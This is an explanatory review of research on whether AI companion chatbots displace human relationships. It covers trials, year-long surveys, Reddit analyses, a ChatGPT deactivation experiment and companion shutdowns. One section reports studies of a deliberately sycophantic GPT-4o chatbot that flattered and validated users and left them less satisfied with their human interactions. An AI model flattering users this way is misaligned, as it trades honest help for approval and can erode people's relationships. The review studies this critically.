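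The comparison groups also differ. In the week-long experiment, the other group only answered questions, so any pleasant activity might have seemed beneficial by comparison. Comparing a chatbot with word games is a harder test, and comparing it with a fellow student is harder still. The trials by Fang and by Kirk compared versions of a chatbot with each other, so if all the versions reduced loneliness equally, neither trial would show it.

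Still, the two sets of findings are compatible, even if every chat brings real relief. Suppose a daily chat lowers loneliness by 6 points for two hours. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the reduction is 0.75 points. In the week-long experiment, 6 points was about 0.2 SD, so 0.75 points is about 0.025 SD. None of these trials could reliably detect an effect that small. A chatbot could therefore help a user in the evenings even if researchers found no change over the month.

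Relief may also shrink with repetition. Kirk and colleagues measured mood before and after each conversation. On average, the relationship-seeking versions lifted it by 2.5 points more than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the lift declined over the month. De Freitas and colleagues saw no further decline after the first day, though their experiment lasted only a week.

### Too few minutes to displace much

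All these trials involved far less use than the companion habits that worry people. The table uses a displacement ratio of 0.11, which would result if companion use took time proportionally from every kind of leisure.

| Trial | Assigned use | Total assigned time | Socialising lost per day of use at 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, week-long experiment | 15 minutes a day | 1.75 hours | 1.7 minutes |
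| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day | At least 3.5 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day | At least 2.3 hours | 0.6 minutes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | 1.7 to 3.3 hours | 0.6 to 1.1 minutes |

Character.AI's chief executive says its users average 80 minutes a day, a rate that would reach the largest of these totals in under three days. Many participants also do paid online studies regularly, so the chats may have taken time from other surveys rather than from friends. For these reasons, one would expect the trials to find no measurable social harm, as they did, even if heavy companion use displaces a lot of human contact.

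The trials are more informative about ways chatbots could displace relationships without taking up much time. Ten minutes could be enough to satisfy someone's need for company, or to make a chatbot seem like a friend. Guingrich and Graziano found a temporary change in the opposite direction on the need for company. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking versions moved people 14 points along a 100-point scale from "tool" towards "friend", with no matching fall in social health. But a month may be too short for such changes to affect real friendships. Surveys that follow users for a year or more can look for slower effects, but they don't randomly assign people to use chatbots.

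A trial of heavier use would need to be large as well as long. If researchers assigned people to an hour a day with a companion or to none, and the true ratio was 0.11, the companion group would lose 6.6 minutes of socialising a day. If people's average daily socialising varied with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the researchers would need about 580 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that loss. If the companion group used it for only ten minutes a day, they would need more than 20,000 per group.

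## What happens to people who use companions for a year or more?

The longest of the chatbot trials lasted four weeks. The evidence on longer use comes from people who chose to use a companion, so their loneliness, or having few people to see, may have led to the use rather than resulted from it.

### What users say about themselves

For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students in late 2021 who had all used Replika for more than a month. In an open question, they asked how Replika had affected the students' relationships with people. Of 976 students, 23% said it stimulated those relationships, 8% said it displaced them and 69% reported neither. The researchers analysed the other 30 separately because they had said, without being asked, that Replika stopped them from attempting suicide. In that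 group, 37% reported stimulation, 13% displacement and 50% neither. In both groups, nearly three times as many students reported stimulation as displacement.

These answers are weak evidence of Replika's effect, because the students had to guess what their social lives would have been like without it. In late 2021, many students were returning to campus after lockdowns, and some may have credited Replika with friendships that would have revived anyway. Stimulation is also easier to notice than displacement. A student who rehearses an apology with Replika and then makes it will remember both conversations, but she won't notice that she would have called her brother if she hadn't been using Replika.

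Sixty-nine percent of respondents reported neither displacement nor stimulation. If 22% of them had lost some contact with people without noticing, and none had gained any, displacement would have been as common as stimulation. The survey also excluded people who had given up on Replika within a month, and satisfied users may have been more willing to spend the 40 to 60 minutes it took. Maples and colleagues wanted further study of their positive findings because of this kind of selection.

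### Which comes first, loneliness or use?

Researchers can follow the same people over time instead of relying on their theories about themselves. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026) writes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 26% to 30% reported some social use in each survey, and that the average frequency didn't change significantly over the year.

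A two-way model uses each person's earlier answers to predict their later ones. In its simplest form, it has two equations:

isolation now = a × isolation last time + b × use last time

use now = c × use last time + d × isolation last time

The terms a and c account for the tendency of people's isolation and chatbot use to stay much the same from one survey to the next. The term b measures whether heavier users become more isolated than their earlier isolation would predict, and d measures whether isolated people go on to use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict. If loneliness leads to use and use has no effect on loneliness, d should be positive and b should be zero. Some versions of the model also compare each person with their own average, which removes lasting differences between people, such as shyness.

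Folk and Dunn first measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. More isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a fall in connection.

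Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure reflects a fairly stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use is unlikely to change. That is plausible, since how isolated people have felt lately should change more easily than whether they feel they belong. But neither measure records how much participants saw other people, so the study can't show whether chatbots displaced any contact.

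Folk told 404 Media that the effects in his study were small and about the same size in both directions. Effects that reinforce each other suggest a downward spiral, but he cautioned against that word because other changes in people's lives could be driving their chatbot use. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, which covered an earlier study of Character.AI users, raised the possibility of a vicious circle.

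The effects also seem too small to cause a spiral. Suppose b and d were both 0.1, with everything measured in standard deviations (SD). If someone's use rose by 1 SD, her isolation would be 0.1 SD higher four months later, which would raise her use by only 0.01 SD four months after that, a hundredth of the original increase.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring displacement because the researchers asked about time with people. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. At the start, all had used the app for more than a month, and half for more than a year. One of the researchers, Robert Kraut, also led the 1998 study of home internet use in Pittsburgh.

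The researchers measured engagement with chatbots in three ways. Interaction intensity combined minutes of daily use with answers to questions such as whether chatbots were part of the person's routine. Companionship use was how much people treated chatbots as social companions, and self-disclosure was how comfortable they were telling chatbots personal things. Well-being was the average of people's answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

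People who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged a year later. More intensive users at the start also had higher companionship use and self-disclosure at follow-up, and for each extra SD of intensity, their odds of still using chatbots were nearly twice as high. At follow-up, people who were more engaged spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being:

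| Engagement at follow-up | Link with in-person time | Link with well-being through in-person time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

People whose interaction intensity was 1 standard deviation (SD) above average spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person than average, after adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and how long they had used chatbots. Each additional SD of in-person time was associated with 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two figures gives −0.024 SD, the part of the link between intensity and well-being that in-person time accounts for.

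Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that lower in-person interaction "mainly" explained the link between engagement and well-being. For intensity, in-person time accounts for about 0.02 of a total link of 0.08, or roughly 30%, and the shares for the other two measures are similar. The researchers drew that conclusion because the remaining links weren't statistically significant, but those links were larger than the ones through in-person time. Among people still using chatbots, the remaining links for intensity and self-disclosure were significant, at −0.11 each.

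### Why this isn't yet displacement

The most serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only at follow-up. To show displacement, they would need to find that people who were more engaged with chatbots in the first year spent less time with others in the second than their earlier contact would predict. Instead, they compared engagement and contact at the same point, and the questions about daily minutes with chatbots and with people covered the same week.

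A man who works from home might use Character.AI heavily throughout the study and see people for half an hour a day in both years. He would strengthen the link that the researchers call displacement, even though his time with people never fell. Their question about in-person time included colleagues and classmates, so having a job or taking a course could make a large difference to the answer. The equation for in-person time also left out well-being at the start, so it did not account for people who were already unhappy and withdrawn.

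The link is also modest. An association of 0.17 corresponds to about 3% of the variation in in-person time, and being male had a stronger association with in-person time (−0.22). People answered in six bands, from less than 10 minutes a day to more than three hours, so the results can't give a displacement ratio. Average chatbot use at follow-up was about half an hour a day. At a ratio of 0.11, that would displace about three minutes with people, which would rarely move anyone from one band to the next. The gap therefore probably reflects pre-existing differences between people, or effects of companions that don't depend on how long people use them.

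Both surveys did measure engagement, which allows a partial check on the order of events. Engagement at the start had no significant direct link with later well-being once the researchers controlled for engagement at follow-up. They also constructed hypothetical measures of use between the two surveys, and the link with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. This would happen if recent use affects people more than use a year earlier, but also if people turn to chatbots when they feel low.

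Only 37% of the original participants completed the second survey. About 95% of the others had left Prolific, the platform used to recruit them, and couldn't be contacted, so the dropout is less damaging than it sounds. But each additional standard deviation in initial intensity of use was associated with 37% lower odds of returning, so the study still lost many of the heavy users who matter most to the debate. Unhappier people were also more likely to return, so the lower average life satisfaction in the second survey (4.41 out of 7, compared with 4.99 in the first) doesn't show that well-being fell.

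Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout by estimating each person's chance of returning and including a term based on that estimate in their equations. Their strongest predictor of returning was the number of paid studies a person had completed on Prolific. The correction is most reliable if that number affects who returns but is not otherwise related to people's social lives. That may not hold, since someone who spends much of the day on online studies may well see fewer people.

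Another concern is that the researchers coded engagement as zero for the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. Some may have quit because they found a partner or a busier job. They would then have no engagement and plenty of company, which would look like displacement in the data even if companions had no effect. The researchers also describe the 108 as having quit Character.AI in one place and chatbots in another. If some had only switched to ChatGPT, zero would be the wrong score for them.

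This coding doesn't seem to have produced the main result, though. When the researchers excluded the 108, the links with in-person time were all still significant, at −0.16 for intensity and −0.11 for each of the other two measures.

### How companionship develops

Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described their relationship with the chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217 over the year. Evidently, some users who start out looking for entertainment or help come to see the chatbot as something more like a friend. A study that recruits only people seeking companionship would exclude these users.

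*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how quickly people come to see a new chatbot as they see their existing companion. The researchers surveyed 303 companion users, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot the researchers had built. At first, people saw it differently from their own companion. From the third week, their views of the two began to converge, and how they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one.

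About a quarter of the participants dropped out. If these were the people who never came to like the new chatbot, the convergence would look stronger than it was. Still, the result suggests that much of the bond comes from the user. This makes the year-long surveys harder to interpret, because a person's readiness to bond with chatbots may be related to how much human company they have or want. All of the participants already had a companion, so the experiment can't show how a first bond forms or whether it affects friendships.

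### Two years of Reddit posts

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts rather than survey answers. It covered what 1,984 Replika users wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The team, led from Aalto University in Finland, compared them with people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. They matched users on how often they posted, the words they used and how much loneliness and distress they had expressed before.

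They then compared how much the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 1% to 1.6% among Replika users and from 1% to 1.1% in a comparison group. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two rises, 0.5 percentage points. The method removes any difference between the groups that stays the same over the two years.

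A text classifier flagged posts as lonely, and the share flagged rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, or about one extra post in every 200. The extra rise was 0.61 to 1.39 points for posts suggesting suicidal thoughts, and posts suggesting depression also increased more among Replika users. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time on test posts. That error rate is high for detecting changes this small, although errors that stay constant over time would cancel out.

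But people's language can change without their feelings changing. Someone who joins a Replika forum may write more about loneliness because other people there discuss it. The date of someone's first post also doesn't show when they started using Replika. Some people may have joined the forum only when something went wrong with their companion, such as when Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, which Yuan and colleagues note distressed many users.

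The posts provided mixed evidence about contact with other people. Compared with people who posted about ChatGPT or voice assistants, Replika users came to reply to others less often relative to how often they started discussions. This change did not differ significantly between Replika users and ordinary Reddit users. How often someone replies to strangers on Reddit is also a poor measure of whether they still see their friends.

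The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, who described both displacement and stimulation. One man rehearsed with a chatbot because his conversations with a friend kept stalling, and said it helped him organize his thoughts. A young woman said she no longer saw a need for a circle of friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human connection first, but ended up in bed chatting with Replika. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, argued in HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that companions raise "the perceived cost of human relationships", so that people eventually stop reaching out.

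The young woman's account fits that theory closely, but it deserves the same caution as the Replika students' accounts of stimulation. HIIT described the research as one of the first causal, long-term studies of its kind, but according to the paper, the design can't establish true causality.

### Could loneliness explain all of it?

Reverse causation can easily account for the link between companion use and in-person time. Suppose companions have no effect on anyone, but people who see less of others tend to be lonelier (a correlation of −0.4 between in-person time and loneliness), and lonelier people use companions more (a correlation of 0.4). These values are invented but wouldn't be surprising. If loneliness is the only connection between in-person time and companion use, their correlation will be −0.4 × 0.4, or −0.16, which is almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues found for intensity.

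In the Reddit study, the researchers matched people on the loneliness they had expressed beforehand, so being lonelier all along can't explain why Replika users' posts changed more. A breakup or a death shortly before someone joined the forum could explain it, because most of the year before would look normal and most of the year after would look worse, whatever Replika did. The interviewees often said they had turned to companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Comparing Replika users with ChatGPT users helps rule out a general interest in AI as the cause, but people are less likely to join a ChatGPT forum because they are grieving.

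Folk and Dunn's finding that chatbot use predicted later isolation is the hardest to explain this way, because their model adjusts for earlier isolation. They also asked participants about relocations, breakups, new relationships and new children. Hedrih reports that these events did not predict more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link between use and isolation. Slower changes, such as friends drifting apart, could still have led someone to use a chatbot more before she felt the full loss.

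Even so, adjusting for earlier isolation may not rule out reverse causation if a single question measures isolation poorly. Suppose that 60% of the variation in people's answers reflects real differences in isolation and the rest is noise. Suppose also that real isolation has a correlation of 0.9 from one survey to the next and of 0.2 with chatbot use, and that use has no effect on isolation. Adjusting for the earlier answer then accounts for only part of the earlier isolation. Chatbot use is correlated with the rest, so the simple two-way model gives a false effect of about 0.06 SD. If 90% of the variation were real, the false effect would be about 0.02 SD.

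This would produce the pattern Folk and Dunn found: an effect of use on the single question but not on the broader measure. Dunn's view that feelings change faster than self-image would explain the pattern equally well. The false effect would be smaller if the model compared people with their own averages, which it may have done, since Folk and Dunn describe their results in terms of increases in use and isolation. They called their analyses exploratory and urged caution about strong conclusions.

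Personality may also explain some of these links. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users and built a model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were among the factors they identified, but usage itself did not directly predict loneliness. This was a single survey, but it suggests that studies that leave out personality and existing friendships may wrongly attribute to companions differences that existed before people used them.

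Reverse causation could also hide a benefit. People who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, even when the painkillers work. Similarly, if companions made lonely people slightly less lonely, users could still be lonelier than non-users, and a survey that adjusted poorly for their earlier loneliness would make the companions look harmful.

Random assignment removes the problem, but the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano lasted only three weeks, and assigning new users to a companion for a year would be expensive and hard to enforce. Deactivation experiments avoid these difficulties by recruiting people who already use companions regularly.

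## What happens when people stop using AI?

Taking AI away from regular users tests displacement more directly than giving it to new users, because regular users have had months to form habits, such as asking ChatGPT about a rash instead of a sister. If those habits have reduced their contact with people, some of that contact should return when they lose the chatbot.

Dora Zhao, a Stanford doctoral student who led a ChatGPT deactivation experiment, gave a more practical reason in an interview for *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026). AI assistants were already common when her team planned the study, so they wanted to know the effects of sustained use. People who have never used AI are also becoming rarer and probably less typical, which makes trials with new users harder to run and interpret.

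### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the comparison group, to do so for one day. The comparison group's one-day break was meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

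A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants answered 11 short daily surveys about their mood, whom they had seen, and how long they had spent socialising and working. They also answered longer surveys before, during and after the break. The researchers surveyed them again two weeks after the break ended. The table gives the differences from the comparison group, with numbers in standard deviations (SD).

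| Outcome | At the end of the break | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | Not asked |
| Time socialising | Higher, with a gap that widened day by day | Not asked |
| Time working | No clear change | Not asked |
| Mood | No clear change | No clear change |
| General well-being | No clear change | No clear change |
| Sense of autonomy | No clear change | +0.18 |

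People who gave up AI for two weeks saw more people and felt less lonely than they otherwise would have, so their AI use had been displacing human contact. The effect on loneliness was small, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The reported p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% interval for this effect from about −0.19 to −0.01. The later estimate of −0.16 is even less precise, so it isn't evidence that the benefit grew.

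The later figure also doesn't show that a two-week break has lasting effects once people return to their old habits. Among the 172 people in the two-week group who shared their usage records, ChatGPT use was still lower than before the break, so people may have stayed less lonely because they were still using AI less.

When people stopped using AI, their loneliness fell, but their mood and general well-being didn't improve. By contrast, giving up Facebook improved people's mood but didn't clearly change their loneliness.

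### Lost minutes or lost occasions

The effects of the break didn't vary with how many minutes a day people had used ChatGPT, but they were larger for people who had started using it earlier. If AI displaced human contact only by taking up time, the heaviest daily users should have gained most. At a displacement ratio of 0.11, someone who gives up 15 minutes of ChatGPT a day would regain less than two minutes with other people, while someone who gives up two hours would regain 13.

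This pattern fits better with the idea that AI removes occasions for people to ask each other for help. How much contact a person loses this way depends on how many questions they have stopped taking to others, and that number may grow over months even if their daily time with the AI stays the same.

Some participants said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking AI as they normally would. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which even brief exchanges with other people improved mood and feelings of belonging. They also note that using AI spares people the social drawbacks of seeking help, such as interrupting a busy colleague or admitting ignorance.

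The widening gap in socialising time also fits this account. It takes time to get back into the habit of asking others, and one conversation can lead to plans for another. If people had simply used the freed time to see friends, most of the increase should have appeared on the first day.

But asking for help probably can't explain the whole effect. When participants described what they had done instead of using AI, only 7.7% mentioned asking other people. If only these people benefited, their loneliness would have had to fall by an average of 1.3 SD to produce an average fall of 0.10 SD across all participants, which is implausibly large. Others may have asked for help without thinking to mention it. Participants also described turning their attention to the people around them, which could increase contact even if they didn't ask for help.

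The evidence against the simple time account is only suggestive. The researchers could barely detect the overall effect, so they could easily have missed a difference between heavier and lighter users. People who took up ChatGPT early may also differ from later users in their jobs or personalities, which could explain why they benefited more from the break.

The results also count against a more hopeful theory, that AI gives people more time for friends by speeding up their work. If that were true, losing AI should have made people work longer and socialise less. Instead, their working time didn't change and they socialised more. But many employees work fixed hours, so they may have got less done instead of working longer.

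### How far to trust the result

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and they had to report every day how many people they had met, so they may well have guessed what the researchers expected. If they had been trying to please the researchers, they would probably have reported better moods too, and they didn't. This is somewhat reassuring, although they may have guessed that the study was mainly about their social lives.

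The groups' payments also differed. People in the two-week group earned an $80 bonus if they gave up AI for the full period, while those in the comparison group earned $5.71. The prospect of $80 could have cheered people up, but again, mood didn't improve.

The payments may have had more effect on who stayed in the study. By the end of the break, 26% of the comparison group had dropped out, against 14% of the two-week group. The model assumes that people who dropped out were like those who stayed and had earlier given similar answers. If this assumption is wrong, the result could be too large or too small.

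By a rough calculation, dropout could explain the whole 0.10 SD effect only if the 82 people (26%) who left the comparison group had ended up about 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed (0.26 × 0.39 ≈ 0.10). This assumes that the people who left the two-week group were typical of it. A difference of 0.4 SD seems unlikely, but a smaller one could still have exaggerated the benefit.

In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished kept to the break. The true share may be lower, because the extension couldn't detect use of Gemini or Claude on a phone. Lapses usually make an effect look smaller. If those who lapsed gained nothing, the effect among the other 81% would be about 0.12 SD (0.10 ÷ 0.81).

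The result also needs replication because the researchers designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.30 SD, three times the size of the effect they found. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, an identical study would reach statistical significance only about 58% of the time. The researchers also departed from their preregistered analysis plan by using a model that drew on every survey, though they report that the planned method gave estimates of similar size and direction.

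Even if the result is right, it may not apply to the most attached users, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded people who would have wanted more. OpenAI funded the participants' compensation but had no part in the design or analysis, and the findings are not favorable to its product.

### From a work tool to a companion

About 85% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of participants' past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection, according to Dolan. The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about AI companions.

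AI companions might displace more human contact than AI work tools do. People tell companions about a bad day or a quarrel with a boyfriend, which they might otherwise have told a friend about. Many users also spend far more than 15 minutes a day with them.

Someone who uses an AI companion may have nobody else to confide in. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age there, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Two weeks without it might have led her to make friends, or left her with nobody to talk to. No published deactivation experiment seems to have recruited people who mainly use AI for companionship, so the closest evidence comes from cases where companies took companions away.

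### When a company takes the companion away

When a company shuts down an AI companion, users don't choose when they stop, so a new partner or a bout of loneliness can't explain the timing, as it could if they had quit on their own. Shutdowns also affect people who would never volunteer for a deactivation experiment. But studies of shutdowns have looked mainly at grief and anger. To learn about displacement, researchers would need to measure how much users saw other people before and after the shutdown.

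Replika's 2023 changes are the best-documented case. On 3 February, an Italian regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide, then restored it in late March for those who had signed up before February. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Its daily averages imply that the share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. The share showed no such rise in the same weeks of 2022.

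Replika's users had lost part of a companion but still had a chatbot to talk to. The same was true of ChatGPT's users in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a backlash so severe that OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user said that her companion "Rui" could not exist without GPT-4o. Neither event can show what people do without AI, because users could keep chatting with one.

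In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would first limit users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then end these chats for them by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Some of the heaviest young users got several more weeks of hour-long chats, according to Sherwood News.

Some young users looked for another bot. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found teenagers pleading for alternatives on Reddit and smaller developers trying to recruit them. Others may never have left, since *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that users could get around the age limits by giving a false age.

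Chinese companies withdrew companions on a larger scale on 15 July 2026, when new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion feature immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. A user surnamed Chen, who had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a bot modelled on her ex-boyfriend, moved her data to Maoxiang and also paid to have him recreated elsewhere, but neither replacement felt the same to her. ABC News reports that other users uploaded their old chats to other companies' apps.

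Moving an AI companion to another app makes sense to people who think of it as separate from the software. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which analysed about 800 Reddit posts on the loss of AI companions, quotes a user who wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." People who thought they could get their companion back tended to keep trying to repair it. One kept loading archives of old conversations into a chatbot, knowing that it would fail again. If users spend the time they used to spend with a companion trying to revive it, losing it doesn't give them more time for friends.

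People who saw the loss as final were more likely to move on, either to another companion or to other activities. The researchers didn't count how many chose each, or how many of those activities involved other people.

Many people looked for another bot, but this is probably less common than these accounts suggest. The accounts come largely from forums about AI companions, where people go to find a replacement or share their anger. Someone who loses her companion and starts having dinner with her sister again has little reason to post about it, so the accounts can't show what most users did.

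### Grief and displacement

Grief over losing an AI companion shows how attached someone was to it, but not whether it had replaced other people. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever and to rate how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 47 for a favourite brand, 64 for Replika and 75 for a pet. People can mourn a dog without having neglected their friends for it, and studies of pet owners suggest that pets mostly add to human relationships.

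In a separate survey of 101 Replika users, respondents felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. Replika may have weakened those friendships, or they may already have been weak. Respondents felt no closer to colleagues and acquaintances than to the apps and brands they used, which the researchers took as a sign that respondents were more reclusive than average.

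AI can also displace human contact when people don't grieve its loss. In the ChatGPT experiment, people regained human contact after losing access to ChatGPT, which most of them used for work. They probably didn't mourn it, and they may never have noticed that it had reduced their contact with others.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who deleted a roleplay app because he was spending more and more time with a fictional knight who protected him. Afterwards he felt "empty" and "broken", though he may have gained time with his wife and children.

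Grief also makes displacement harder to measure in the first weeks after someone stops using a companion. A grieving user may withdraw from everyone, which would hide any displacement, or lean on friends more than usual, which would exaggerate it. Researchers should measure users' contact with other people again several months later, when the grief has had time to fade.

The Chinese shutdowns would have allowed a good test because, according to *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), some companion services withdrew features while others continued with adjustments. Researchers could have compared how much time users of each kind of service spent with friends before and after July. Some users had a lot of time to regain. A student named Li told Sixth Tone that she used to chat with her companion for more than five hours a day. Even if each minute of chatting displaced only 0.11 minutes with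 other people, she would have lost 33 minutes a day with them, nearly as much as the average American spends socialising.

Researchers may soon have another chance to study what happens when people stop using an AI companion. In October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. Zhang and colleagues had already asked hundreds of people who had used Character.AI how much time they spent with others in person. If the platform closes, Zhang's team could ask the same people again and compare those who lost their companion with those who had already moved to another service.

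## Do companions change how people judge and handle human company?

An AI companion could make human relationships worse without taking any time from them. Suppose a woman's closest friend usually listens to her problems for ten minutes and then brings up her own. This seemed fair to the woman until she spent several months talking to a chatbot that never changes the subject. She still sees her friend every week, so the displacement ratio is 0, but she now thinks her friend is self-absorbed. Companions could also change how people treat each other. For example, they might make a user slower to apologise, or better at it if she rehearses with the companion first.

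### Five studies of a flattering chatbot

In early 2026, researchers at Oxford and Stanford tested whether sycophantic chatbots change people's standards for human company, in five studies with 3,075 American adults. The sycophantic and neutral chatbots both ran on GPT-4o, which tends to flatter people, so the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD).

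| People | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 228 | Support people want from someone close and from AI | They wanted more emotional support (0.77) and validation (0.64) from someone close, but no more information |
| 391 | One conversation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot | The sycophantic one gave more emotional support (0.54) and validation (0.73), but no more information |
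| 592 | The same, followed by questions about discussing the problem with a confidant | After the sycophantic one, people expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt more that they had talked enough (0.27) |
| 1,364 | Three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | People were less satisfied with their social interactions with the sycophantic one than with the neutral one (0.26), but spent about as much time with others |
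| 500 | Short conversations with all three chatbots, unlabelled | 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one |

The sycophantic chatbot was therefore better than the neutral one at providing the kinds of support people mainly want from friends and family. The effects on what people expected of a confidant were small. An increase of 0.18 SD in expected effort moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The researchers also asked only about the conversation people expected to have, not whether they went on to have it. And people may have felt they had talked enough because the chatbot had met their need to talk, not because their standards had changed.

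In the three-week study, participants had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal problems, such as whether to end a friendship. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The shift appeared early and lasted until the study ended.

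This result compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show the effect of using AI at all. The newsletter technosapiens, in *New study*, blurred this by reporting that people "in the AI condition" were less satisfied with their human interactions. The researchers asked about social satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys. Compared with not using AI, the sycophantic chatbot may have made people less satisfied, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfied. The researchers did compare the general well-being of AI users with that of the group without AI, and found a hint of a small benefit from AI.

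The study also doesn't rule out a small drop in time spent with other people, though it makes a large one unlikely. With roughly 340 people per group, the estimated difference was −0.05 SD, with a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.10. If people's daily socialising varies with an SD of 40 minutes, the lower end would be a loss of eight minutes a day.

The researchers think satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to making users feel as understood as the people in their lives did. With the neutral chatbot, participants felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic one, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. That fits the idea that users' standards changed, but the 41% may be too high, because someone who quarrels with her brother, for example, will feel less understood by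 people, which narrows the gap, and less satisfied with her social life, whichever chatbot she uses.

It isn't clear whether the effect would grow with longer use. Participants felt slightly more understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, but in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less and less understood, especially by the warmer versions.

A higher standard could also be good for people. technosapiens suggests that we could all do more to make those around us feel listened to. A man whose wife never asks about his day might learn from a chatbot that he misses being asked, and tell her so. Much depends on what users come to expect, because a friend can learn to ask more questions but can't always agree, and would be a worse friend if she did.

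### What five minutes with a stranger can do

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human company directly. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger.

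Shi and colleagues concluded that talking to AI makes people more likely to choose it again, but their figures suggest that talking to a stranger changed people's choices more. Among those who talked to the chatbot, 68% had chosen AI beforehand, and that share barely changed. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share choosing AI fell from 62% to 46%. These changes are approximate because the question was worded a little differently after the conversation, but most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who became more open to human company after trying it.

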